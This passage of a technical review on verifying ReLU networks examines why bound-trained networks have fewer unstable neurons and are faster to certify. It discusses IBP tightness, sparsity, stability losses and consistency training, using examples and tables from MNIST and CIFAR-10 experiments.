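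### Equal radius and equal distance from the limit

Most comparisons test every network at the same radius. This is the right design for someone who needs a guarantee at, say, ε = 0.1 and wants to know which training method makes that possible. But it cannot fully separate a network that is hard to analyse from one that is less robust. At ε = 0.1, the box may reach far beyond the natural network's nearest counterexample while staying well inside the region where the bound-trained network is safe.

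Distance from that boundary affects verification time. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) found that properties are easy to decide when they hold or fail by a large margin and significantly harder when the margin is small. Two networks tested at the same radius may therefore differ in solve time partly because one is closer to its boundary.

The comparison could instead use a separate radius for each network and image. Let r* be the smallest radius at which a counterexample exists. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) calls this the exact robustness radius and finds it by binary search with a complete verifier. Each network would be tested at the same fractions of r*, for example 0.5·r* and 0.9·r*. Every property would be true, so quick refutations could not distort the times.

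If the natural network still needed a much longer search when each network was tested at the same fraction of its own r*, its internal structure would be harder to analyse even after allowing for its lower robustness. If the difference disappeared, much of the apparent difficulty would have come from testing the natural network closer to its limit. Matching the margin between class scores would not be a substitute, because multiplying the last layer by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing r* or any answer.

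Testing both networks at the same fraction of r* still gives them boxes of different sizes. If r* is 0.02 for the natural network and 0.12 for the bound-trained one, then at 0.9·r* the verifier would check radii of 0.018 and 0.108. The natural network would have the advantage of a box one-sixth as wide in every coordinate, and the result would not show whether anyone could certify it at a useful radius.

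The bound-trained network might also do worse than usual. In Tjeng and colleagues' experiment, r* is greater than 0.1 for over 95 per cent of the test images, so a radius close to r* would probably often exceed 0.102, where the number of unstable neurons rises sharply. Equal-radius tests at 0.1 don't reach this region. A matched comparison could therefore narrow the gap between the training methods for reasons unrelated to natural training.

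### The difficulty of finding each network's limit

Computing r* is an exact verification problem. For each wrong label, Troxell and colleagues use a mixed-integer program to find the smallest change to the image that makes the wrong label score at least as high as the right one. The smallest result over all wrong labels is r*. On all but small naturally trained networks, many of these programs would probably time out, and dropping the affected images would leave the easiest ones.

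Estimates that take less computation introduce a different bias. An attack can miss counterexamples, so the radius it gives is at least r* and often too large. An incomplete verifier gives a radius that is too small, and the size of the error depends heavily on training. For the small naturally trained networks of Tjeng and colleagues, the best such estimate was less than half of the true value, while bound training aims to make the estimate tight. An experiment that set its radii with an incomplete verifier would therefore give the natural network a much easier test relative to its true limit.

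The OVAL21 benchmark, described in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), combines the two estimates to set a radius for each image and network. One binary search finds the largest radius at which an attack fails, and another finds the smallest at which an incomplete verifier fails to prove robustness. The benchmark uses a radius two-thirds of the way from the smaller value to the larger. Its developers chose this procedure because a shared radius can make some properties easy for every verifier and others too hard for any of them.

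*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) also searches for a separate radius for each image, guided by the verdict and the size of the search tree. Both procedures are sensible for comparing verifiers, but they would partly hide differences between training methods. They adjust the radius until the problem is hard, while a comparison of training methods needs to measure how readily the problem becomes hard.

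No published study seems to compare natural, adversarial and bound training at equal fractions of each network's exact limit. The closest design is a pair of benchmarks from the same competition, SRI ResNet A and B. To compare training methods directly, their developers used one architecture and trained one network against a weaker attack and the other against a stronger one. They set each test radius to at most 0.7 times the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. The radii therefore depend on each network's apparent robustness, but attacks only estimate the exact limit, and neither network was trained naturally or with bounds.

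Troxell and colleagues use exact limits to compare verifiers rather than training methods. On 31 problems with radii just below r*, the five verifiers they tested each answered between 19 and 27 correctly within 600 seconds. At 0.999·r*, several verifiers reported nonexistent counterexamples, mainly because of numerical tolerances. A comparison of training methods would need to use radii further from the limit, because rounding errors can decide the result this close to it.

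## Why training on bounds leaves fewer unstable neurons

Training can make a neuron provably stable by narrowing its interval or by moving it away from zero. A loss computed from bounds can reward both. This is easiest to see with IBP because its arithmetic is simple. IBP is also the usual choice in practice, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

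### One neuron with a gap and one without

It helps to describe each interval by its centre and its half-width. If c and h are the centres and half-widths of the values entering a layer with weights W and biases b, then IBP gives the neurons of that layer

c′ = Wc + b,  h′ = |W|h,  l = c′ − h′,  u = c′ + h′,

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. The ReLU turns negative limits into zero, and the interval from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0) goes on to the next layer. In the first layer, every input coordinate has half-width ε. A neuron with weights w therefore has half-width ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

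Take an image of two pixels, (0.5, 0.5), and let ε = 0.1. Neuron A has weights (3, −2) and bias −0.3. Its centre is 1.5 − 1 − 0.3 = 0.2 and its half-width is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so its interval is [−0.3, 0.7] and it is unstable. When its input is 0, the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle relaxation allows any output up to

−l·u/(u − l) = 0.3 × 0.7 / 1 = 0.21.

This height is the relaxation gap, the triangle's largest error for this neuron. Neuron B has weights (1, 0) and bias −0.1. Its centre is 0.4 and its half-width is 0.1, so its interval is [0.3, 0.5]. The neuron is always on, so its gap is zero.

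A first-layer neuron is stable when its centre is at least ε‖w‖₁ from zero. Adding 0.3 to the bias of neuron A moves its interval to [0, 1], which makes it stable without narrowing the interval. Dividing its weights and bias by ten instead gives [−0.03, 0.07], which reduces the gap to 0.021 but leaves the neuron unstable. Small weights therefore make a neuron stable only if they are small relative to its centre. The largest ε at which a neuron stays stable is |c′|/‖w‖₁, which is 0.04 for neuron A and 0.4 for neuron B.

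IBP uses a looser relaxation than the triangle. It keeps only the lowest and highest output, so for neuron A it allows an input of −0.3 together with an output of 0.7. Even for neuron B, which is linear over the box, IBP discards the fact that a low input means a low output.

### What a loss on output bounds rewards

Suppose a network chooses between the correct label and one wrong label, and its margin is 0.5 − r, where r is the output of neuron A. A second network has margin 0.7 − r, where r is instead the output of neuron B. At the original image both margins are 0.3, so both networks have the same natural training loss, 0.554.

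Over the box, neuron A's output can rise to 0.7 and neuron B's to 0.5. The lower limits on the margins are then −0.2 and 0.2, and the losses computed from them are 0.798 and 0.598, so gradient descent on this loss favours a neuron like B. In the network with neuron A, the margin limit is 0.5 − (w·x + b + ε‖w‖₁). The ε‖w‖₁ term penalizes the absolute size of the weights in proportion to ε. The limit also improves if the centre, w·x + b, moves down.

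The same mechanism works outside robustness. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) studies networks that replace a complicated function inside a larger optimisation problem. It adds penalties based on IBP bounds to the training loss, which is possible because the bounds have usable gradients with respect to the weights.

Adversarial training would also favour neuron B in this example, because an attack can actually reach the margin of −0.2 by changing the image to (0.6, 0.4). Xiao and colleagues make the general argument for a linear network, whose output can rise by at most ε‖w‖₁ over the box. Training against the worst attack therefore amounts to an ℓ1 penalty, which is known to drive many weights to zero. They also observed many sparse layers in nonlinear networks, but found that adversarial training alone did not make exact verification efficient. The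 extra benefit of bound training must come from the difference between the computed bounds and the true worst case.

### Stable neurons that the bounds cannot prove stable

In the first layer, interval arithmetic gives the best possible limits, as Tjeng and colleagues note, because the pixels vary independently. In later layers, the incoming values depend on the same pixels. IBP does not account for this, so its limits can be wider than necessary.

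In a small example adapted from Xiao and colleagues, a network input x between 0 and 1 feeds two neurons, which receive x + 2 and −x + 2. Both are always on. A neuron in the next layer adds their outputs and subtracts 3.5, so its input is always (x + 2) + (−x + 2) − 3.5 = 0.5. Interval arithmetic puts the two outputs in [2, 3] and [1, 2] and their sum in [3, 5], so it bounds the next neuron's input by [−0.5, 1.5]. This neuron is truly stable, since no allowed x switches it off, but it is not provably stable under IBP. A verifier with only these bounds would count it as unstable, with a relaxation gap of 0.375. The tighter interval arithmetic of Xiao and colleagues uses the fact that both earlier neurons are always on to cancel the x terms and find the exact value.

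Suppose now that the margin is that constant 0.5, and that the two weights on x are p = 1 and q = −1. As long as both neurons stay on, the margin is (p + q)x + 0.5. It depends on the weights only through p + q, which is zero, so every attack gives a loss of 0.474. IBP computes a half-width of (|p| + |q|)/2, so its lower bound on the margin is −0.5 and the loss on the bounds is 0.974. Shrinking the weights to 0.9 and −0.9 leaves the network's output unchanged everywhere in the box. The adversarial loss stays the same, but the loss on the bounds falls, and it keeps falling until both weights are zero and the bound is exact. Bound training therefore penalizes slack that has no effect on the adversarial loss.

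The slack in interval bounds may still shrink as a side effect of training that doesn't target it. Xiao and colleagues compared plain interval arithmetic with the exact verifier's own bounds on three adversarially trained MNIST networks. Interval arithmetic overcounted the unstable neurons in the third layer by 120.5 per cent for the network trained and tested at ε = 0.1, by 84 per cent at 0.2 and by 18.5 per cent at 0.3. These networks were also trained with an ℓ1 penalty and had weights pruned, so it is unclear how much of the drop adversarial training caused.

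In IBP-trained networks, the number of neurons that are truly unstable is close to the number that IBP cannot prove stable. In their CTBENCH comparison, Mao and colleagues used sampling to estimate the first number from below and IBP to bound it from above. For an IBP-trained network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the results were 0.97 and 1.26 per cent of neurons, so at most 0.29 per cent are stable but not provably so with IBP. The gap was wider for MTL-IBP, which uses a mixed loss, at 1.53 and 3.42 per cent. Very few neurons really switch after IBP training, so the low count of unstable neurons is not just a result of better bounds.

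### How tight the bounds become

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure slack directly. They begin with a multi-layer network without ReLUs, whose layers multiply into a single matrix. Over a box of radius ε, the true half-width of each output is the corresponding row sum of |W_L ⋯ W_1| times ε. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying and gets the row sums of |W_L| ⋯ |W_1| times ε. In the example above, the true calculation is |1 − 1| = 0, and the IBP calculation is 1 + 1 = 2. The paper defines propagation tightness as the true half-width divided by the IBP half-width. It is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when nearly all of the interval is slack.

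IBP bounds are loose when weights are random because positive and negative terms cancel in the true calculation but not in IBP. For a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons, the expected ratio of the true interval's width to the IBP interval's width is about 0.056 before training, so the IBP interval is about 18 times too wide. The ratio falls with the square root of the network width and exponentially with depth.

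The paper then proves that IBP training increases tightness, but under conditions that limit what the theorem can explain. The network must again have no ReLUs. The ratio must be the same for every output and input, and a change in the weights must affect the IBP width sufficiently more than the true width. The theorem also covers only the extra loss from widening the box from a point to radius ε. To first order, a gradient step that lowers this extra loss does not lower tightness. An actual training step also follows the ordinary loss at the original image, which may lower tightness. A machine-checked version of the proofs now exists, but it confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

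Evidence for ReLU networks must therefore come from experiments. The paper fixes each neuron in the state it has at a given image and compares how fast the true interval and the IBP interval grow as the box widens. On a small MNIST network, this local measure differed from the exact ratio by less than 0.5 per cent for radii up to 0.05 and by 2.2 per cent at 0.1. The table gives results for one four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT is a certified training method that works layer by layer without IBP bounds. Its accuracy figures come from earlier literature.

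| Training | Radius | Accuracy (%) | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 2/255 | 81.2 | 0.001 | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4 | 0.009 | 60.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| PGD (adversarial) | 8/255 | 69.3 | 0.007 | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

The IBP interval grows about a thousand times as fast as the true one after adversarial training at 2/255, but only about a quarter faster after IBP training. In a separate experiment with a smaller network, Mao, Müller and colleagues varied the training radius from 0.00001 to 0.05, and tightness barely changed under adversarial training. At the smallest radii, adversarial training is almost the same as natural training, so naturally trained networks probably have equally loose IBP bounds.

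A network can be certifiable without tight IBP bounds. For example, COLT's tightness at 2/255 is only 0.009, but its certified accuracy is more than nine percentage points higher than that of IBP training. An exact verifier does not depend on IBP alone, and solving linear programs may remove the slack that prevents IBP from certifying a network. Tightness also doesn't directly measure how many neurons switch, because the local measure holds every neuron in a fixed state. A network could have perfectly tight intervals and still have many that cross zero.

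### Why IBP switches neurons off

The IBP loss affects unstable neurons only indirectly, whereas some regularisers penalise instability directly. In a network with one hidden layer, the lower limit on a margin uses the lowest output of every neuron that raises the margin and the highest output of every neuron that lowers it. An unstable neuron's lowest output is zero, and a small change in its weights leaves it at zero, so only its highest output, u, changes. The loss can therefore lower u but has no immediate way to raise l, the lower bound on the neuron's input. This effect ends when u reaches zero and the neuron is always off.

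Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, observed this bias in deeper networks. Almost all neurons are unstable at the start of training, and most gradually become either always on or always off, much more often off. A neuron that is always off passes on an interval of zero width, so it adds no slack to later layers.

The initial instability arises because intervals widen as they pass through the network. Under a common way of initializing the weights, a layer where each neuron has n inputs widens the average interval by a factor of √n/4. For the largest layer in the experiments, with 32,768 inputs, the factor is about 45. Training methods therefore usually raise the radius gradually from zero to its target during a warm-up phase.

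Too many dead neurons harm the classifier, because they contribute nothing to its output and block the gradient. Shi and colleagues added batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales the values in each layer, and a term that balances the always-on and always-off neurons during warm-up. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, removing only the balancing term raised the error on unchanged images from 51.72 to 53.08 per cent and the verified error from 65.58 to 66.74 per cent, averaged over five runs. Making neurons stable by switching them off can therefore reduce both certified and ordinary accuracy.

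The bias toward always-off neurons that Shi and colleagues found may not extend beyond IBP. Tjeng and colleagues report counts for a small convolutional network trained on linear-program bounds instead. At ε = 0.1, an average of 3,130 neurons are always off and 1,553 always on, compared with 875 always off and 3,383 always on under adversarial training. The versions trained on bounds for larger radii have more always-on neurons than always-off ones. At ε = 0.4, only 279 are always off and 4,352 are always on. The triangle relaxation behind linear-program bounds is exact for a stable neuron in either state, so there is less reason for training to favor the off state.

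With both kinds of bound, the reward for stability stops once a neuron is stable. Moving an always-off neuron further below zero doesn't improve the IBP bounds, and the triangle's gap is zero as soon as the interval stops crossing zero. This would explain why so many neurons in the bound-trained network became unstable at 0.102, just past the training radius. Training had moved their intervals far enough to clear zero at 0.1, and there was little reward for moving them further.

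### Less work for the search

Narrower intervals also help in the last layer, where the verifier compares the class scores. Bound training pushes these scores apart over the whole box, which is why the verifier could drop about twice as many labels before its search when the small network was trained on bounds. Each remaining label needs its own binary variable in the mixed-integer program, so dropping labels reduces branching in the same way that stabilising neurons does.

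The effects reinforce each other through the layers. An unstable neuron passes a loose interval to the next layer, which makes neurons there more likely to appear unstable. When more early neurons are stable, the later intervals are tighter and the relaxation at the start of the search has fewer triangles.

This first relaxation is often enough, as it was for over 95 per cent of the test images on the small network trained on linear-program bounds at ε = 0.1. Used as an incomplete verifier, the training bound already proves 94.18 per cent of the images robust, and the true share is 95.62 per cent. It therefore misses only 144 robust images in the test set of 10,000. A mixed-integer solver starts from a linear program that is usually at least as tight as the training bound, so little remains for the search to prove.

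At larger radii, the training bound leaves more robust images unproved. For the version trained and tested at ε = 0.4, there are 1,351 such images, and the mean number of search nodes rises from 1.91 to 57. The number of unstable neurons rises much less, from 121 to 173. The size of the search may therefore depend on how tight the training bound is, as well as on how many neurons the search could split on.

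### The cost of being easy to bound

IBP can analyse only a restricted class of networks exactly. In a two-layer network without ReLUs, it is exact only if, for each input and output, the product of the weights has the same sign along every path between them. Mao, Müller and colleagues show that if no weight is zero, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d combined matrix are free, or 19 out of 100 for ten inputs and ten outputs. This restriction is consistent with the accuracy column in the table above, where tighter networks are less accurate at both radii.

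It also affects the choice of architecture. When the same group trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. Extra width kept helping, but the gains were small. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network raised its certified accuracy at 2/255 from 55.85 to 56.18 per cent.

A tighter relaxation could partly reduce the drawback. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask which piecewise linear functions a ReLU network can represent so that the computed bounds are exact on every box. With one input, IBP allows this for every function that only rises or only falls, but not for some convex functions, such as |x|. The triangle relaxation allows it for all of these.

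With two or more inputs, even the triangle gives inexact bounds for some very simple functions, such as the maximum of x and y. A network can compute this as y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 1. The input of the ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle allows ReLU outputs up to (x − y + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the whole expression. IBP gives an upper bound of 2. Baader and colleagues prove that every finite ReLU network that computes this function has inexact triangle bounds on some box.

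The result doesn't prove that bound-trained networks must be inaccurate. An earlier theorem, which Baader and colleagues cite, guarantees that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as one likes and has IBP bounds equally close to exact. Such a network may be hard to find by training, or its size may be the obstacle. Tighter relaxations have tended to train worse than IBP. Baader and colleagues cite work by Nikola Jovanović and colleagues that attributes this to the loss, because among the common relaxations only IBP has both the continuity and the sensitivity properties that gradient descent needs.

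*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) extends the analysis to relaxations that treat several neurons together. Even if such a relaxation captures each layer perfectly, it remains inexact for some ReLU networks. But every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by some network for which the relaxation is exact, which no relaxation that treats neurons one at a time can achieve. In principle, then, training on multi-neuron bounds could make networks easy to verify with less restriction on what they compute. An exact verifier avoids the restriction altogether because it can split the neurons whose relaxation is too loose, but splitting adds search time.

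### A certifiably trained network that stayed hard to verify

Tjeng and colleagues suggest robustness itself as another explanation for stable neurons. A network that must give the same answer across the box would tend to keep many of its neurons in the same state, whatever estimate of the worst case it trains on. All the robustly trained networks they examined had a sizeable share of stable neurons. But robustness cannot account for the whole difference, since the two versions of the small convolutional network are about equally robust yet differ widely in their number of unstable neurons.

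The network trained on semidefinite bounds, the slowest to verify in their comparison, is a harder test for both explanations. It shows that training on a guaranteed bound is not always enough to make exact verification easy. Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang developed the network and computed its bounds with semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. It has 500 neurons in one hidden layer, of which an average of 298 were unstable, and the exact verifier could not rule out any label in advance. Verification took 312 seconds per image, against less than 4 for the adversarially trained network with 400 neurons in two hidden layers.

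The exact verifier reached its time limit on 16.45 per cent of the images. The training method's own semidefinite verifier proved 372 of these images robust. Over the whole test set, the exact verifier proved 69.19 per cent of images robust and the semidefinite verifier proved 65.23 per cent. Together they proved about 72.9 per cent.

The instability probably comes from the form of the training bound, which limits how quickly the margin can change as the image changes, whichever neurons are on. A network can satisfy this limit while many of its neurons switch, as long as their combined effect on the margin stays small, so the loss doesn't specifically push each neuron's interval away from zero. The network's many tiny weights probably also contributed to the long verification times, since setting them to zero made it considerably faster to verify.

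The mismatch also appears between incomplete verifiers. Xiao and colleagues report that Raghunathan and colleagues tested their semidefinite verifier on a network trained with linear-program bounds, and the linear-program verifier on their own network. Each verifier proved less than 10 per cent of the images robust on the network trained for the other.

IBP and linear-program bounds suit a verifier like that of Tjeng and colleagues, which uses both kinds of bound and then searches with the triangle relaxation. The triangle is the tightest relaxation that treats neurons one at a time, so in principle it can prove, without any search, any property that IBP proves. A semidefinite bound accounts for how neurons act together, so the solver may have to split many neurons to prove a property that the semidefinite verifier proves without splitting any. An exact search that used semidefinite bounds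 at each step might find this network much easier, but Tjeng and colleagues did not test one.

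## What happens when stability or sparsity alone is changed

Bound-trained networks differ from adversarially trained ones in instability, tightness of bounds and accuracy, so comparing two networks cannot show which difference makes verification fast. Experiments that change one property and keep the others as constant as possible provide better evidence. Most of the researchers who ran them wanted faster verifiers or harder benchmarks, but the experiments also test how each property affects verification speed.

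### Removing weights

A network is sparse when many of its weights are zero. Each zero removes a term from the constraints of the mixed-integer program, so the linear programs inside the search become smaller even if the number of neurons to split stays the same. Xiao and colleagues tested sparsity on MNIST at ε = 0.1, with the verifier and the small convolutional architecture of the earlier comparison. They started from adversarial training and added one step at a time:

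- an ℓ1 penalty on the weights;
- weight pruning, which sets weights smaller than 0.001 to zero;
- ReLU pruning, which replaces a neuron with zero if it is on for less than 10 per cent of the training images, and makes it linear if it is off for less than 10 per cent;
- a loss term that rewards stable neurons.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Unstable ReLUs | Proved (%) | Undecided (%) | Mean solve time |
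|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 99.17 | 1,518 | 19.0 | 77.0 | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 penalty | 99.00 | 505 | 82.2 | 13.8 | 22.0 s |
| + weight pruning | 98.99 | 503 | 89.1 | 5.8 | 11.7 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94 | 278 | 91.6 | 2.9 | 6.4 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68 | 101 | 94.3 | 0.05 | 0.49 s |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others because it covers only the first 100 test images, with a limit of one hour each, while the other rows cover all 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds. At equal limits, the ℓ1 penalty would make verification between 6 and 135 times as fast. The upper figure is the ratio of the reported means, 2,970 and 22 seconds. The lower figure assumes that every undecided image in the second row would have used a full hour, which would raise that row's mean to about 500 seconds. The proved shares are safer evidence, because the verifier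 had 30 times as long per image for the first network and still proved less than a quarter as large a share.

This supports the earlier suggestion that an ℓ1 penalty helped Tjeng and colleagues verify their adversarially trained network, whereas Croce and colleagues could not verify theirs.

However, the ℓ1 penalty affects stability as well as sparsity, cutting the number of unstable neurons by two-thirds. In the first layer this is expected, since smaller weights give narrower intervals. Gradient descent with an ℓ1 penalty also tends to leave weights tiny rather than exactly zero, so much of the speedup in this step probably came from stability.

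Weight pruning is a cleaner test of sparsity because it barely changes the number of unstable neurons, which goes from 505 to 503. Mean solve time falls from 22.0 to 11.7 seconds, the undecided share from 13.8 to 5.8 per cent, and build time from 79 to 19 seconds. Sparsity therefore makes this network roughly twice as fast to solve. The speedup would probably be larger without the time limit, because timeouts account for about 17 of the 22 seconds before pruning and only 7 of the 11.7 seconds after it.

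Tjeng and colleagues found a larger effect when they pruned the 500-neuron network trained on semidefinite bounds, which was the slowest to verify in their comparison. They set the smallest weights in each layer to zero and scaled up the rest to keep the layer's total absolute weight the same, without retraining the network.

| Hidden-layer weights removed | Test error (%) | Robust error (%) | Timed out (%) | Mean time |
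|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | 14.36 to 30.81 | 16.45 | 312.4 s |
| 50% | 4.22 | 14.60 to 25.25 | 10.65 | 196.0 s |
| 80% | 4.22 | 15.03 to 18.26 | 3.23 | 69.7 s |
| 90% | 4.93 | 17.97 to 18.76 | 0.79 | 22.2 s |

In the last three rows they also removed a quarter of the output layer's weights. The 80 per cent setting is the most informative because it makes verification more than four times as fast and hardly changes test error. At 90 per cent, verification is 14 times as fast, but the network is less robust. The verifier found counterexamples for 17.97 per cent of the images, compared with 14.36 per cent for the original network.

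Tjeng and colleagues suggest that the speedup comes from having a smaller program to solve and a narrower range of coefficients, since a wide range can cause numerical trouble for a solver. They do not report how many neurons remained unstable. The rescaling keeps the average width of the hidden neurons' intervals roughly constant, so narrower intervals are an unlikely explanation, but pruning could still have moved some intervals away from zero.

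### A loss that rewards stability

The last step in Xiao and colleagues' experiment adds a penalty for unstable neurons. Ideally the penalty would depend only on whether the limits l and u have the same sign, but such a function jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent could not use it. They use a smooth substitute for each neuron:

F(l, u) = −tanh(1 + l·u).

If l and u have opposite signs, their product is negative, and the penalty rises towards 1 as the product becomes more negative. The penalty is 0 when l·u = −1, and about −0.76 when one of the limits reaches zero. Once the neuron is stable, the penalty continues to fall, but never below −1. Training multiplies these penalties by a weight that sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy, then adds them to the adversarial loss.

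Writing the interval in terms of its centre c and half-width h makes the effect easier to see. Then l = c − h and u = c + h, so l·u = c² − h² and

F = −tanh(1 + c² − h²).

The penalty falls when the interval's centre moves away from zero in either direction or when the interval narrows, which are the two ways to make a neuron stable. Neuron A from the earlier example had the interval [−0.3, 0.7]. The gradient of F pushes its lower limit up about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as hard as it pushes its upper limit down, so the neuron tends to become always on. The stability loss pushes a neuron towards whichever stable state is closer, whereas IBP training tends to switch unstable neurons off.

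A drawback of the tanh is that a neuron with a very wide interval gets no useful signal, because the penalty is practically flat there. For an interval of [−3, 3], it is almost exactly 1. Loose bounds in deep layers could therefore weaken the method. Xiao and colleagues increased the radius gradually during the first half of training, which keeps the early intervals narrow, and used their tighter interval arithmetic for the smaller networks. When they used plain interval arithmetic at ε = 0.2 instead, the network had 217 unstable neurons and a mean solve time of 8.5 seconds, hardly better than without the stability loss.

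To isolate the effect of the stability loss, they trained networks that differed only in the weight given to it. At the highest weight, the MNIST network for ε = 0.1 had 16 per cent as many unstable neurons as the control and was verified 65 times as fast, but its test accuracy was one percentage point lower. For the main MNIST experiments they chose lower weights, which reduced accuracy by less than half a point. Each cell below gives the result for the control network first and for the network with the stability loss second. The controls already include the ℓ1 penalty and both kinds of pruning.

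| Dataset and radius | Unstable ReLUs | Mean solve time | Test accuracy (%) | Proved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.43 → 0.49 s | 98.94 → 98.68 | 91.58 → 94.33 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.41 → 1.13 s | 98.40 → 98.10 | 86.45 → 89.79 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.80 → 2.78 s | 97.75 → 97.33 | 77.99 → 80.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.75 → 13.50 s | 64.64 → 61.12 | 45.53 → 45.93 |
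| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.91 → 22.33 s | 50.69 → 40.45 | 7.09 → 20.27 |

The speedups range from 4 to 13 times on MNIST and from 1.6 to 3.7 times on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was almost identical with and without the loss (95.13 and 95.12 per cent), so the extra proofs came from the verifier finishing on more of the robust images rather than from greater robustness.

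On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training for stability nearly tripled the share of inputs proved robust, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points and accuracy under attack from 31.28 to 26.78 per cent. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons. The speedup at this setting is weaker evidence about stability because the less accurate network may also compute a simpler function.

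The table also shows that the number of unstable neurons is not enough to predict solve time. The three MNIST networks trained with the stability loss have between 101 and 108 unstable neurons, yet their solve times differ almost sixfold. The CIFAR-10 network for 8/255 has 54, about half as many as the MNIST network for ε = 0.1, but takes 45 times as long to solve. Xiao and colleagues noticed that some problems remained slow despite having few binary variables, but did not establish why.

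### Consistent neurons without computed bounds

Liu and colleagues object to penalties on bounds for one radius, and their objection applies to the stability loss. Their alternative, neuron behaviour consistency, computes no bounds. It compares the ReLU inputs at the original image x with those at another point x′ in the box. An inner search similar to PGD looks for the x′ where the neurons behave most differently than at x, and training then reduces that difference.

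Counting the neurons that switch would give no usable gradient, so the method measures the cosine similarity between each layer's values at x and x′. Small layers get more weight than large ones because Liu and colleagues expect strict constraints on large layers to limit what the network can learn. Another term keeps the output at x′ close to the output at x. Like an attack, the search can miss the worst point, so a low loss does not prove that any neuron is stable.

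The table gives results for one of their MNIST networks, with about 170,000 parameters. They trained it for ε = 0.3 with four methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs at clean and perturbed images. The verification times exclude images with counterexamples.

| Test radius | Training | Stable ReLUs (%) | Survived attack (%) | Proved (%) | Mean time |
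|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | PGD | 66.1 | 88.8 | 71.3 | 33.8 s |
| | TRADES | 27.7 | 96.0 | 85.6 | 21.6 s |
| | Stability loss | 20.5 | 95.8 | 71.8 | 41.2 s |
| | Consistency | 68.0 | 96.4 | 91.8 | 8.8 s |
| 0.3 | PGD | 37.2 | 80.0 | 8.2 | 113.0 s |
| | TRADES | 2.9 | 92.8 | 13.3 | 108.5 s |
| | Stability loss | 1.4 | 91.8 | 3.9 | 116.6 s |
| | Consistency | 53.9 | 91.4 | 47.4 | 72.9 s |

The consistency method gives the most proofs and the shortest times at both radii. But across training methods, more stability does not always mean faster verification. At radius 0.2, the PGD-trained network has more than twice the TRADES network's share of stable neurons, yet it takes longer to verify. A larger network, with 1.9 million parameters, is a clearer example. After consistency training, 52.5 per cent of its neurons were stable at ε = 0.3, but the verifier proved none of the 1,000 images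 robust.

The stability loss performed surprisingly poorly in Liu and colleagues' comparison. At ε = 0.3, the radius used in training, only 1.4 per cent of neurons were stable and the verifier proved 3.9 per cent of the images robust. Xiao and colleagues had proved 80.68 per cent robust at the same radius, with about 98 per cent of neurons stable, on what appears to be the same architecture. Liu and colleagues don't mention the ℓ1 penalty and pruning used in the original method, and the flat part of the tanh may also have contributed to the poor results. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that a well-tuned stability loss performs this badly.

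These MNIST results also don't test the objection about the radius very well, because every test radius is at or below the training radius. A neuron that is truly stable over a large box is also stable over any smaller box inside it. The objection matters most when someone verifies a network beyond its training radius, and testing that case would require a separate experiment.

The most convincing evidence comes from adding the consistency term to other methods. On the larger network at ε = 0.2, adding it to the stability loss raised the share of stable neurons from 4.3 to 78.9 per cent and the share of images proved robust from 1.5 to 88.5 per cent. Test accuracy fell by 0.5 points and accuracy under attack by 0.3 points, so greater robustness can't explain the increase in proofs. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned naturally trained networks with each method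 and kept test accuracies within one point of each other. The verifier again proved the most images robust for the consistency method, so its advantage doesn't come from sacrificing more accuracy than the other methods.

Liu and colleagues also describe methods that edit a network instead of changing its loss. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar make a trained network sparse by solving a mixed-integer program, an approach Liu and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for large networks. Another method, linearity grafting, replaces unstable neurons with linear ones. Both edits can change the function the network computes, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new structure from that of the new function.

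### The same function with more unstable neurons

Neuron stability can be changed without changing any of a network's outputs, so the network's accuracy, margins and distance to the nearest counterexample stay the same. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, describe ReluSplitter, a program that does this by replacing stable neurons with small groups of unstable ones.

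Let z be the input to a ReLU, with limits l and u. ReluSplitter picks a value τ between these limits and two scaling factors, one positive and one negative. With factors 1 and −1, the replacement is

a = max(z − τ, 0),  b = max(τ − z, 0),  m = max(a − b + τ, 0).

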